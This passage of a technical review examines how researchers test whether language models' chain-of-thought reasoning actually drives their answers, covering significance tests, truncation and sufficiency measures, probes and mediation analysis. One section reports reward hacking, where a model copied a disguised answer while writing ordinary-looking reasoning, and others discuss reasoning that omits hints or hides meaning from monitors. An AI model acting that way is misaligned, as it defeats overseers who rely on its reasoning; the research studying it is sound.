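| GPT-4, FOLIO, negated statements | 204 | 10 (4.9 points) | No |
| GPT-4, multiplication, rewording | 500 | 22 (4.4 points) | No |

At this threshold, an arrow can appear only if the model's answers change from right to wrong on at least eight problems, even if none change from wrong to right. Eight problems are 1.6% of a set of 500 but 3.9% of FOLIO's 204. A drop of 1.8% on FOLIO is about four problems, so p cannot be lower than 0.125. Suppose an intervention's true effect is to turn right answers wrong on 3% of problems and never the reverse. The test would detect this effect about 98% of the time with 500 problems but only about 27% of the time with 204.

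A missing arrow can therefore mean that there is no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect one. For GPT-4 on FOLIO, the net loss would be insignificant only if at least 12 problems were lost and 2 gained. With exactly those counts, the 95% confidence interval for the loss would run from about 1.4 to 8.4 points. It would be odd to conclude from this that the reasoning has no effect, but the classification counts an insignificant result as no effect, so GPT-4 on FOLIO becomes an example of isolation.

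Four of the five type IV (isolation) results from 2024 also come from FOLIO and LogiQA, the two tasks without gold-standard steps. The researchers had the fewest chances to find an X → Y arrow on these tasks, because a single test decided whether there was one. False arrows are less of a concern. Bao and colleagues ran 120 tests on the four models, so at a threshold of 0.01 we would expect only about one false positive even if none of the interventions had an effect.

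### Changes that accuracy does not register

McNemar's test measures net change, so losses and gains can cancel. GPT-4 solved 22 fewer multiplication problems when the instruction was reworded, but the difference was not significant. Under the exact test, a net loss of 22 is non-significant only if at least 68 answers switched between right and wrong, for instance 45 lost and 23 gained. Rewording would then have changed the outcome on about one problem in seven, even though the graph has no Z → Y arrow.

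Accuracy also stays the same when one wrong answer replaces another. It would not have changed even if a hint had moved all 109 of GPT-3.5's wrong sums to the number the user suggested. Comparing the answers would reveal such changes, but the experimenter would also have to measure how often answers change without any intervention, which is easy at temperature zero and harder with random sampling.

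Setting positive effects to zero discards more information. Fu and colleagues do this because they expect every intervention to do harm and want to avoid confusing the causal relationship. But an unexpected improvement is still an effect. In one of the 2024 runs, with two worked examples in GPT-3.5's prompt, putting random digits in its addition steps raised accuracy by a significant 6.2 points. The reasoning must have influenced the answer somehow, but the 2025 classification records an effect of 0%.

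R-ATE has a further problem when the baseline is low, because it divides by that baseline. The base version of Mistral-7B, a small open model, solved one of 500 addition problems without the hint and none with it, so its R-ATE was 100%. The effect is not significant, but it still counts toward the model's average over six tasks, which is 36.9% with addition and would be 24.3% without it.

On multiple-choice tasks the formula has the opposite bias. ProofWriter offers three options, so a model that lost all use of its reasoning could still get a third of the answers right by guessing. Corrupting reasoning steps lowered R1's accuracy from 0.893 to 0.793, an R-ATE of 11.2%, but the loss is 17.9% of the gap between its original accuracy and the guessing rate. The original denominator makes more sense for hints, which can push accuracy below the guessing rate by steering the model toward a particular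 wrong option. Fu and colleagues warn against comparing R-ATEs between different kinds of intervention.

### The same models under two sets of criteria

When Fu and colleagues reclassified the four older models, seven of the 24 types changed. At least for GPT-4, the changes did not come from new data, since every accuracy they give for it after an intervention is the one implied by the 2024 results. They describe the addition task as nine-digit, but the GPT-4 figures are those for six-digit addition.

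The difference arises because Fu and colleagues dropped every test that used gold-standard steps or reworded instructions. That left one test per arrow: corrupted steps for X → Y, and a hint next to the model's own steps for Z → Y. Applying only these two tests to the 2024 results reproduces 23 of the 24 new types.

| Model and task | 2024 | 2025 | Significant results that no longer count |
|---|---|---|---|
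| GPT-4, GSM8K | I | IV | Gold-standard steps: +5.2 points |
| GPT-4, ProofWriter | III | I | Hint next to gold-standard steps: −6.0 |
| Llama-2-70B, addition | III | I | Hint next to gold-standard steps: −30.4 |
| Llama-2-70B, multiplication | III | IV | Gold-standard steps: +18.0; hint next to them: −5.2 |
| Llama-2-70B, GSM8K | III | IV | Gold-standard steps: +35.6; hint next to them: −22.4 |
| Llama-2-70B, ProofWriter | III | I | Hint next to gold-standard steps: −20.8 |
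| Llama-2-7B, ProofWriter | III | II | Gold-standard steps: +13.8 |

The exception is GPT-3.5 on multiplication. Adding a hint next to the model's own steps lowered its score by 4.2 points. Bao and colleagues did not mark this effect as significant in their first version, but they count it as significant in the 2025 version. Without the arrow for this effect, this model and task would have moved from full connection to a causal chain.

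Under the narrower criteria, Llama-2-70B now has two causal chains, the same number as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while Llama-2-7B still has none.

There is a reasonable case for dropping the gold-standard steps. They give the model a solution it may not have been able to write, so a gain in accuracy shows that the model can use good reasoning, but not necessarily that it uses its own. Dropping them has a serious drawback for Llama-2-70B on GSM8K, though. Gold-standard steps raised its accuracy from 55.2% to 90.8%, yet this pairing of model and task is now classified as an example of isolation. As with GPT-4 on the same task, memorization cannot be the whole explanation.

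The hint results raise a different difficulty, because the effect of the instruction depends on which reasoning the experimenter holds fixed. On addition, a hint lowered Llama-2-70B's accuracy by an insignificant 3.6 points when the model was given its own steps, but by 30.4 points, to 2.8%, when it was given gold-standard steps. The larger drop can't be explained by the model having more right answers to lose, since without the hint it was less accurate with gold-standard steps (33.2%) than with its own (45.8%).

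The test with the model's own steps is closer to ordinary use, so it is better for describing how a model normally behaves. Finding out whether a user can talk the model out of sound reasoning requires the other test. Neither test measures a single, definitive Z → Y arrow, so anyone who assigns a type based on one of them should state which reasoning was in the prompt.

### Effects of the intervention itself

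The baselines give some evidence that models treat pasted text differently from text they are writing. GPT-3.5 got 67.4% of additions right when it wrote its steps and answer in one go, and 78.2% when the experimenters pasted those steps back in and asked for the answer. Pasting alone thus made a difference of 10.8 points, six times the 1.8-point effect of the random digits. Bao and colleagues compare one pasted version with another, so their result is a fair estimate of the effect of the digits, but they measured it on pasted steps, where the model already behaves differently.

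*Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that decide whether to intervene, uses a similar control. Removing the reasoning entirely made the base model intervene almost every time, but this changes the text's format as well as its content. The paper therefore compares truncated reasoning with neutral filler text. The content still had a modest effect, which the removal test had overstated.

A corruption test can also pick up an effect of format. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, points out that solutions in GSM8K usually end with a line that states the answer. Corrupting the last third of such solutions lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open model, by 76 points. When Garcia deleted only the answer line from the same 300 solutions and repeated the corruption, accuracy fell by 4 points (p = 0.022). Without that line, the test would no longer have given evidence for an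 X → Y arrow at the 0.01 threshold that Bao and colleagues use.

In a further experiment, Garcia kept the steps correct and made only the final line wrong. Models with about 7 billion parameters then got almost nothing right. Larger models followed the wrong line less often. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, did so 30% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-32B about 1% of the time. This is therefore mainly a problem for tests on small models, where the apparent effect of the reasoning on the answer may partly reflect copying of the final line. It also makes Bao and colleagues' choice to negate only the last third of a logical argument more questionable, since an argument normally states its conclusion there.

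When a model copies a conclusion stated in its reasoning text, the text does affect the answer, so the arrow is real, but this doesn't establish that the model needed its reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) shows the difference. Replacing the reasoning with ellipses changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of 20 pairs of model and dataset. Substituting incorrect reasoning changed more answers, including more than half of every model's answers on a task about anachronisms. Reasoning contributed least to accuracy on that same task. The models could answer without any reasoning but often followed a misleading argument when given one. A test that relies on corrupted steps would draw an X → Y arrow here, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the model normally works out its answers in the text.

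The opposite error is also possible, because a model may notice that a step is wrong and stop relying on it. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) studied this in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on 256 additions of three-digit numbers. The researchers edited one number in the reasoning, such as changing 511 + 30 to 611 + 30, and checked whether the model then wrote 641. On average, the model followed the edit 39.3% of the time.

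Kang and colleagues then looked at the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. For one of the addition steps, the model followed the edit 21.1% of the time when it ran normally. When they made it use attention patterns recorded from unedited problems, it followed the edit 73.3% of the time. With patterns recorded from other edited problems, the rate was 14.7%, so fixing the attention patterns did not by itself cause the increase. The model seems to have relied heavily on this step when it was unedited.

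When the model could continue freely after an edit, it explicitly corrected the error in 73.3% of 60 sampled continuations. The error reached the final answer in only 3.3%, so a test based on accuracy would have found almost no effect.

Forcing a model's attention is itself an intervention and could create dependence that is absent in normal use. These sums are also easy enough that the model may be able to answer without its steps when one looks wrong. It would be less able to do this on harder problems, so corrupted steps should do more damage there. This finding casts the most doubt on the missing X → Y arrows for GPT-4 on addition and GSM8K, since a model that gets 95% or more of the answers right is likely to notice a random digit.

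## Cutting the reasoning short and reading it without the question

A model may detect a corrupted step and stop relying on it, but reasoning that is cut short contains no planted error. Yu and colleagues therefore use truncation to test the first condition of the ideal chain, that the answer depends on the reasoning for a given question. To test the second condition, that the question adds nothing to the reasoning, they give another model the reasoning with and without the question. They call the two measures Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) and Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR).

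### Causal Importance of Reasoning

CIR is derived from the early-answering test of Lanham and colleagues. They cut each chain of thought after every sentence, asked the model for an answer, and counted how often that answer matched the one given after the full reasoning. They summarized the counts as an area over the curve, which is 0 if truncation never changes the answer. Researchers still use the test. *CASE* (2026), for example, includes it as one of four faithfulness metrics.

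CIR uses probabilities instead of matches, so it also registers a change in confidence that leaves the answer the same. Let the reasoning have n tokens, and let p_k be the probability that the model gives its own final answer after reading the question and the first k tokens of reasoning. Then

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \text{JS}(p_k, p_n)$$

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Each distribution here has two outcomes, the final answer and anything else, so

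$$\text{JS}(p,q) = H\!\left(\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(H(p)+H(q)\big), \qquad H(p) = -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

With base-2 logarithms, JS ranges from 0, when the two probabilities are identical, to 1, when one probability is 0 and the other is 1. Yu and colleagues do not state their base. Natural logarithms would make every value about 31% smaller.

Suppose a question has four options, and the model gives its eventual answer a probability of 0.25 when it is guessing and 0.95 after the full reasoning. The divergence between these is 0.971 − (0.811 + 0.286)/2, or about 0.42. The table uses ten evenly spaced cut points, the last at the end of the reasoning. Yu and colleagues use a similar ten-part version when they need to use less compute.

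| When the answer emerges | Probability before any reasoning | Cut points at 0.25 | Cut points at 0.95 | CIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | 0.25 | 1 to 9 | 10 | 0.38 |
| At the fourth cut point, followed by checking | 0.25 | 1 to 3 | 4 to 10 | 0.13 |
| By the first cut point, followed by checking | 0.25 | None | 1 to 10 | 0 |
| Before the reasoning starts | 0.95 | None | 1 to 10 | 0 |

In each of the first three rows, the reasoning turns a guess into near certainty, yet CIR falls from 0.38 to 0 across them. CIR averages over cut points, so it depends heavily on how late the answer emerges. In one analysis, Yu and colleagues treat values below 0.15 as low, which would include the model that solved the problem by the fourth cut point and then checked its work. If that model had stopped writing there, the same reasoning would have scored 0.32. Nine tenths of what the model that scored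 0.38 wrote might have been padding.

The full formula cuts after every token, which mostly removes the confusion between the last two rows because a single token rarely determines the answer. But CIR is still close to 0 when the answer emerges very early.

### Answers that emerge early

Sharp jumps like those in the table are common. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut the reasoning off after each sentence and also had the models answer with no reasoning. They dropped every case in which the model was right without reasoning or gained little confidence from reasoning. In 3,119 of the remaining texts from GPT-OSS-20B, the largest rise in confidence from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

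That rise came 43% to 68% of the way through the reasoning for GPT-OSS-20B, depending on the dataset. For Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google, it often came only 13% to 23% of the way through. With the probabilities from the table, a jump at 13% would give a CIR of about 0.05, and a jump at 68% would give about 0.29. A difference in CIR between the two models could therefore mostly reflect how much they write after finding the answer.

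Scalena and colleagues call the later steps epiphenomenal, meaning they have no effect on the answer. This seems too strong, because when they altered half of the numbers in those steps, on problems from a mathematics competition, the answer changed in 28% of runs. The way they locate the jump also makes checking look less useful than it is. They look for the rise in confidence in the *final* answer, so if a check overturns an earlier answer, the jump comes at or after that check. Successful corrections therefore count as reasoning before the jump, and the checks left after it are mostly ones that changed nothing.

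Such corrections seem to be rare. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that the text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4% to 3.5%.

### Answers fixed beforehand

The simplest way to tell whether a model reached its answer early in the reasoning or had it before the reasoning began is to report p_0, the answer's probability before any reasoning, separately from the average. In the table, p_0 is 0.25 for the model that solved the problem by the first cut point and 0.95 for the model that already had the answer.

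A high p_0 can also come from a habit of picking a particular option. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) found this in models that scored no better than chance. A model that always picks option A gives the same answer with and without reasoning, so Lanham and colleagues' test makes its reasoning look unfaithful, even though the model hadn't worked out an answer beforehand. Shuffling the order of the options reveals this habit.

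Even without such a habit, a high p_0 shows only that the model could have answered without reasoning. When it does reason, it may still take the answer from the text. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) suggest that a model's ability to answer without the text can mislead dependence measures. They compared human labels of reasoning with a score for how much the answer's probability changes when one step is removed. Among correct answers, reasoning that people had labeled faithful scored 0.23 on average, and reasoning labeled post hoc scored 0.41. If the score tracked faithfulness, the faithful reasoning would have scored higher. Their explanation is that a model that really solved the problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, while a rationalization is tied more tightly to its answer. A score based on how the answer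 shifts as the reasoning gets longer, which is closer to CIR, also put the two groups in the wrong order.

It isn't clear how much this counts against the measures, given Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to testing faithfulness with human ratings. But it is a good reason not to treat a low score as proof that the reasoning had no effect on the answer. Lanham and colleagues also point out that reasoning written after the model has settled on a conclusion can still be faithful, since the model might accurately describe how it got there.

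A model's internal activations provide another source of evidence. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that predict a model's eventual answer from its activations partway through the reasoning. When DeepSeek-R1 answered a question about the term "New World Order", the probe assigned over 90% probability to R1's eventual answer from the first step, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. On a question about Python, by contrast, the probe gave one option the highest probability until step 38, when R1 considered how Python 3 differs from Python 2 and the prediction and the written reasoning changed together.

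Probes can also find answers that truncation misses. In smaller models distilled from R1, probe accuracy rose as the reasoning went on, while the accuracy of forced early answers stayed flat. Boppana and colleagues suggest these models may not be used to being interrupted. If so, CIR would place the answer too late in these models and overstate the importance of later reasoning.

However, a probe may pick up a word that the model is about to write instead of a decision it has made. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on puzzles where the reasoning names several candidates. Just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate, their probes identified that candidate 96.6% of the time but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. In a different setup, using Qwen3-8B and general knowledge questions, the final answer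 was easier to read than the upcoming candidate. Anyone using a probe to tell when a model made a decision should therefore check what the model was about to write at that point.

This problem is less serious for a probe applied before the reasoning begins, when the model is not about to name an answer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, such probes predicted the final answer with an AUC above 0.9 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) for 14 of 20 model-task pairs. Pushing the activations in the direction the probe had found often flipped the answer. But the researchers pushed at every token after the prompt, so they also changed the reasoning. In one case, the model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and then gave the answer that followed from this. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model's state before the reasoning determined the answer by itself.

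Yu and colleagues also checked their low scores by training separate models to answer directly. On tasks where CIR and SR both ended below 0.15, these models did about as well as the reasoning models. The tasks can evidently be learned without written reasoning, which makes it more likely that the reasoning models were not using theirs.

### TRACE and reward hacking

An answer that comes too early can also be a sign of cheating. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure called TRACE to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a loophole instead of solving the task. In one experiment, the researchers put the correct answer in the prompt, disguised as a problem ID. The model learned to copy it while writing reasoning that looked ordinary.

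TRACE cuts the reasoning at several points, forces an answer at each, and plots the average reward against the share of the reasoning used. The TRACE score is the area under this curve, so a high score corresponds roughly to a low CIR. Using reward makes a difference when the checker accepts many answers. In another experiment, the checker accepted any negative number, and a model could exploit this by giving a different negative number at each cut. The early reward would raise the TRACE score, whereas the changing answers would raise CIR as if the reasoning had mattered.

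On math problems with the disguised answer, TRACE separated hacked from honest responses almost perfectly, with an F1 score near 1.0 (F1 combines the share of hacks caught with the share of flagged responses that were actually hacks). A much larger model that read the reasoning for signs of cheating scored about 0.7.

An honest model that solves a problem early and then checks its work also gets a high TRACE score. The researchers therefore use the model's average score before training as the threshold and flag responses above it. They acknowledge that training might teach a model to write more than it needs, which would raise its score without any hacking. They propose measuring this effect on questions with no loophole. The same comparison would help with CIR, which could fall during training because the model does more checking.

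### Sufficiency of Reasoning

To compute SR, Yu and colleagues first delete the model's answer from its reasoning wherever it appears in exactly the same form. They then give the remaining text, X′, to GPT-4o-mini twice, once with the question Q and once without it. The prompt tells this reader to follow the reasoning exactly, use no outside knowledge, and reply that it found no answer if it can't reach one. If R is the reader's reply, then

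$$\text{SR} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } R(Q, X') = R(X') \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Two texts from their trained models illustrate the procedure. One solves 91a + 101 = 2103 by subtracting 101, writing 91a = 2002 and dividing to get 22. With "22" deleted, a reader can still divide 2002 by 91, so both replies should be 22 and SR should be 1. The other text answers a question about how Lucas is related to his child James, and its reasoning only states, twice, that Lucas is James's father. With "father" deleted, nobody could recover the relationship without the question, so SR should be 0. However, a low SR can simply reflect a problem with only one step, which leaves little else to write.

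The formula compares the two replies with each other, not with the model's own answer. If an error in the reasoning led the reader to 21 both times, SR would be 1 even if the model had answered 22. As written, the formula also gives 1 when the reader finds no answer either time. Yu and colleagues report scores near 0 for vague reasoning, so either they don't count two missing answers as a match or the reader tends to solve the problem itself when given the question.

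Scores from two similar readers, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, correlated at 0.97, but a weaker reader might need more of the steps written out. Yu and colleagues call SR permissive because reasoning can score well without containing every necessary step.

A model could also score well by copying the question into its reasoning, since the reader would then have the question both times. The stricter variant, written SR−, prevents this by removing paraphrases of the question as well as the answer. But it could also penalize legitimate reasoning. A solution to a matrix puzzle may need to start by writing down the matrix, and the later steps may not make sense without it.

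Neither version measures whether the model used its reasoning, so the toy model that argues clearly for B but takes its answer from the hint would get an SR of 1. Detecting that failure requires CIR, where the answer's probability would be high from the start.

SR in turn detects a failure that CIR misses. Suppose a model has no clear preference between two options, writes a page of generalities, and ends with "so the answer is A". If the probability of A is 0.5 at the first nine cut points and 1 at the last, CIR is 0.28, although the page contains no reasoning. CIR measures a real effect here, because the last line determines the answer. But once the "A" is removed from that line, a reader without the question has no basis for choosing an answer.

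Reasoning that scores well on both measures could still encode something different from what a reader takes it to mean, as in the program that adds 10 to every number it writes. Lanham and colleagues tested for one kind of hidden meaning by having another model reword the reasoning. Accuracy stayed almost the same on nearly every task, so the model they studied was probably not storing useful information in its choice of words. But rewording normally leaves numbers unchanged, so this test would not expose a code like that program's.

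## Direct and indirect effects, and edits whose right consequence is known

The tests described so far count any change in the answer, or in its probability, as a sign that the reasoning matters. Suppose a model works out how many pens are in 12 boxes of 5, and an experimenter changes the 5 in its reasoning to a 6. If the model now answers 72, it has evidently used the edited number as the number of pens per box. If it still answers 60, the edit had no effect on the answer. If it answers 61, the edit changed the answer, but not in the way the text implies. Perhaps the model lost track of the calculation, or the conflict between its reasoning and the question affected its answer. A test that only checks whether the answer changed does not distinguish 72 from 61.

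Checking whether the model gives the answer implied by an edit is most informative when many answers are possible. On a yes-or-no question, the answer can change only to the other option, so a model that guesses after an edit will match the implied answer half of the time.

Researchers have used two methods in which they can predict how the answer should change. In mediation analysis, they give the model reasoning that it wrote under a hint and measure whether its answer moves toward the hinted option. In the other method, they use tasks where a fixed rule determines the answer from the written text, so each edit has exactly one right consequence.

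### Natural direct and indirect effects

A hint can affect a model's answer in two ways. The model may write different reasoning because of the hint and base its answer on that reasoning, or it may adopt the hinted answer regardless of the reasoning it wrote. Mediation analysis separates these effects by combining the prompt from one run with the reasoning from another.

Let Z be 1 if the prompt contains the hint and 0 if it doesn't. Let X(z) be the reasoning the model writes in each case, and let Y(z, x) be 1 if the model gives the hinted answer after prompt z and reasoning x. Following definitions that Judea Pearl published in 2001, the natural direct effect (NDE) and natural indirect effect (NIE) are

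$$\text{NDE} = E[Y(1, X(0))] - E[Y(0, X(0))]$$

$$\text{NIE} = E[Y(0, X(1))] - E[Y(0, X(0))]$$

The natural direct effect (NDE) measures the effect of adding the hint while keeping the reasoning that the model wrote without it. The natural indirect effect (NIE) measures the effect of replacing that reasoning with what the model wrote when it had the hint, while leaving the hint itself out of the prompt. The effects are called "natural" because the model itself wrote both versions of the reasoning.

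For example, suppose a hint favors option B, and the reasoning argues for B in 20% of cases without the hint and 80% of cases with it. The model then answers B with these probabilities:

| | Reasoning argues against B | Reasoning argues for B |
|---|---|---|
| No hint in the prompt | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Hint in the prompt | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Without the hint, the model answers B in 22% of cases (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7). Adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning raises this to 42% (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9), so the natural direct effect (NDE) is 0.20. Keeping the old prompt but using the reasoning written under the hint gives 58% (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7), so the natural indirect effect (NIE) is 0.36. Making both changes gives 78%, so the total effect is 0.56, and a little under two thirds of it is due to the change in reasoning.

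The two effects add up to the total only because the hint raises the probability by the same amount in both columns. If the 0.7 were 0.4, meaning that the model follows an argument for B mostly when the hint also points to B, the NDE would be 0.26 and the NIE 0.18, but the total would be 0.62. Neither measure includes the remaining 0.18, which appears only when the hint and the reasoning are both present.

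In a causal chain the natural direct effect (NDE) is zero, and in a common cause structure the natural indirect effect (NIE) is zero. Bao and colleagues already measured something close to the NDE when they put a wrong hint next to the model's own steps. Mediation analysis adds the NIE. Putting random digits in the reasoning doesn't measure it, because the hint would not have caused those digits.

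Paul, West and colleagues (2024) had earlier used mediation in *Making Reasoning Matter*, with accuracy as the outcome. They altered the question instead of adding a hint. For instance, GPT-4 rewrote "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" as a question about Neptune, with reasoning that reached the opposite conclusion. They then paired the original question with the reasoning for the altered one. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions like this one, the swap lowered accuracy by 40.0 points for GPT-4 and 15.3 for ChatGPT. On the GSM8K math word problems, ChatGPT's accuracy fell more, by 56.3 points compared with 21.0 for GPT-4. GPT-4 tended to judge the substituted math steps wrong and write correct ones. A drop in accuracy on a math problem does not show whether the new answer was the one the swapped reasoning implied.

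### Hints that the reasoning never mentions

In the usual hint test, a chain of thought counts as unfaithful if the hint changed the answer and the text leaves this out. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that this confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. They tested three small models (Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-4B) on three sets of science and general knowledge questions, and repeated part of the work on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model.

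Zaman and Srivastava used three kinds of hint. One was a statement that a Stanford professor favored a particular option, another put the answer in metadata tags, and the third marked options with black squares in both the worked examples and the question. When a small model switched to the hinted answer, its reasoning did not acknowledge the hint in at least 80% of cases, according to a judge model. They then took reasoning that didn't mention the hint and measured the direct and indirect effects on the probability of the hinted answer.

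| Hint | Which effect was larger |
|---|---|
| Professor | Direct for Gemma-3-4B on two datasets; indirect for Llama-3-8B on two; often similar |
| Metadata | Usually direct |
| Black squares | Usually indirect |

With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, so a hint can influence the answer through the reasoning even when the reasoning doesn't mention it. In one example, the question was whether you can transport a coin along a sea of mercury. Without the hint, the model wrote that the coin would sink or be unable to move, and answered no. When the professor favored yes, the model wrote that the flowing mercury would pull the coin along, and answered yes without mentioning the professor.

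The metadata hint reveals the answer most openly, which probably explains why models often took the answer directly from it. For Qwen3-32B, the indirect effect of this hint was negative, meaning that the reasoning the model wrote with the hint present made the hinted answer less likely once the hint was removed. This would happen if the model argued for a different answer and then gave the hinted one anyway.

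The size of the indirect effects is uncertain. The sample texts end with lines such as "So, the answer is: A) Yes", and the paper doesn't describe removing these lines before pasting the reasoning into the prompt without the hint. If the lines were left in, a model could produce an indirect effect just by copying the stated answer. In Garcia's experiment, deleting the answer line removed most of the apparent effect of corrupted reasoning, which suggests that such copying matters a great deal for small models. Llama-3-8B may also have had few cases in which the indirect effect was larger. After the professor hint, most of this model's reasoning was empty or degenerate, and only 24 of 175 texts on one dataset and 16 of 150 on the other were usable in a related test.

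The opposing view is that leaving out a hint that changed the answer is itself unfaithful. *Thought Branches* (2025) uses "unfaithful" this way, for reasoning that omits causally relevant information, and notes that such omissions have raised doubts about monitoring models through their reasoning. In the mercury example, a reader who wants to know whether outside opinions sway the model would see only claims about physics, even though the professor's influence passed through those claims.

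Zaman and Srivastava reply that no short text can list everything that affected an answer. They sampled many chains of thought per question and found that, with 16 samples, Gemma-3-4B acknowledged the professor hint at least once in close to 90% of cases. They take this as a sign that a single chain of thought is merely compressed. This is weak evidence, because if each text had an independent 10% chance of mentioning the hint, 81% of sets of 16 would contain a mention. They point out that the rate hardly rose for the other two hints, but that would also happen if each text had a very low chance of mentioning them. Someone who reads only one chain of thought also doesn't benefit from mentions in the other 15.

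Both sides are right about different properties. The ideal causal chain requires only that the hint's influence pass through the reasoning, which can happen even if the hint doesn't appear in it. A reader can then check the argument about mercury and find that it is bad, but can't find out why the model made it, even if the indirect effect is large.

### Edits with one right consequence

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which the model fills in a structured text before it decides, and a fixed rule determines which decision follows from that text. They tested 12 open models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, and turned off the thinking mode of those that had one. Free-form reasoning seldom has a fixed rule linking it to a decision, so edits to its individual sentences require other methods.

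| Task | What the model writes | Rule for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| RiceChem (grading chemistry answers) | A true/false checklist | Count the items marked true |
| AVeriTeC (fact-checking) | Yes/no answers to questions about a claim | Combine them into "supported" or "refuted" |
| TabFact (claims about tables) | A formal query | Run the query |
| CRUXEval (predicting a program's output) | The value of each variable, line by line | Finish the calculation |

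In one CRUXEval example, a function adds 1 to its input and then doubles the result. For an input of 3, the trace should contain y = 4 and the output should be 8. If an experimenter changes the trace to y = 7, the output that follows from the edited trace is 14.

If the model's text was wrong, the experimenters replaced it with the correct text (a correction). If the text was right, they changed it to imply a different answer (a counterfactual edit). The model then had to answer immediately after the edited text, so it had no room to write out a repair. This avoids one of the main problems with corrupting free-form reasoning.

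Let X be the model's text and Y its answer, let X* and Y* be the edited text and the answer after it, and let C be the rule. Somov and colleagues report two main scores:

$$F_{\text{before}} = P\big(Y = C(X)\big), \qquad F_{\text{both}} = P\big(Y = C(X) \text{ and } Y^* = C(X^*)\big)$$

The first is the share of cases in which the answer fits the model's own text. The second also requires the new answer to fit the edited text. They report the share that fit after the edit separately. Averaged over the 12 models, the results are:

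| Task | Fits before | Fits after | Fits both times | Gap between before and both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 18 points |
| AVeriTeC | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 24 points |
| TabFact | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 7 points |
| CRUXEval | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 24 points |

Somov and colleagues put the gap at around 18 to 23 points on three of the four tasks, excluding the largest model, Qwen3-235B, which has the widest gap. On code traces, that model's answer fit its own trace in 74% of cases, but fit both the original and the edited trace in only 16%.

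Models followed counterfactual edits more often than corrections, most clearly on RiceChem and TabFact. This is surprising because a corrected text agrees with the question, and a model that ignored the text and solved the problem itself would also get credit for following the correction. Somov and colleagues conclude that edited text disrupts a good answer more reliably than it repairs a bad one. But the two edits apply to different problems. Only problems the model had got wrong received corrections, and those are probably harder, so the model may also be worse at applying the rule to them. This resembles the bias from scoring only correct answers. A fairer comparison would use the problems with wrong texts and give the model both the right text and an altered version of it.

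### Ignoring the text or misapplying the rule

A model might rely entirely on its checklist and still miscount the items, so a gap between the two scores doesn't show that the model ignored the checklist. Suppose a model always bases its answer on the checklist but makes a mistake in 37% of cases, independently before and after the edit. Its answer would match the checklist 63% of the time before the edit, and would match it both before and after the edit 40% of the time (0.63 × 0.63). This 23-point gap is larger than the average gap on RiceChem.

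Comparing the scores before and after the edit is a better test. A model that relies on the text and applies the rule equally well both times should get about the same score.

| Model and task | Fits before | Fits after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, RiceChem | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, RiceChem | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-235B, RiceChem | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-32B, CRUXEval | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-235B, CRUXEval | 0.74 | 0.17 |

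On RiceChem, the larger models did no worse when the checklist changed. Their remaining gaps of 6 to 13 points seem to come from occasional counting errors, and the objection holds.

It fails on code traces, where Qwen3-235B's score fell from 0.74 to 0.17 after the edit. Arithmetic is unlikely to explain the fall, since a model that can double a 4 can presumably double a 7. More likely, the model worked out the output from the program, which was still in the prompt. The pattern across the Qwen models supports this, as those that were better at code seem to have needed the trace less. From the smallest model to the largest, the score before the edit rose from 0.26 to 0.74, while the score after it fell from 0.26 to 0.17.

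The other two tasks are harder to interpret because they have only two possible answers. On AVeriTeC, the average of 0.55 after the edit is close to what guessing would give. The instructions also require the model to base its verdict on the checklist but don't explain how to combine the answers, so models had to infer the rule from worked examples. On TabFact, answers fit the text more often after the edit, presumably because many of the models' own queries could not run. The score of 0.48 also looks like guessing.

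One could check this directly by counting how often the model repeats its old answer after an edit. A model that ignores the text should repeat it, while a model that miscounts should often give a number that is neither the old answer nor the correct new one. Somov and colleagues score only whether the new answer fits the edit, but RiceChem and CRUXEval have enough possible answers to make this check worthwhile.

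### Tools, instructions and preference training

Somov and colleagues tried to settle the question by giving the model a tool that applies the rule. The model had to pass its checklist, query or trace to the tool, and the tool's output counted as the answer. Across eight models, the gap fell below 3 points in most cases. The exceptions were mainly small models on RiceChem, such as Gemma-2 2B, which still had a gap of 26 points.

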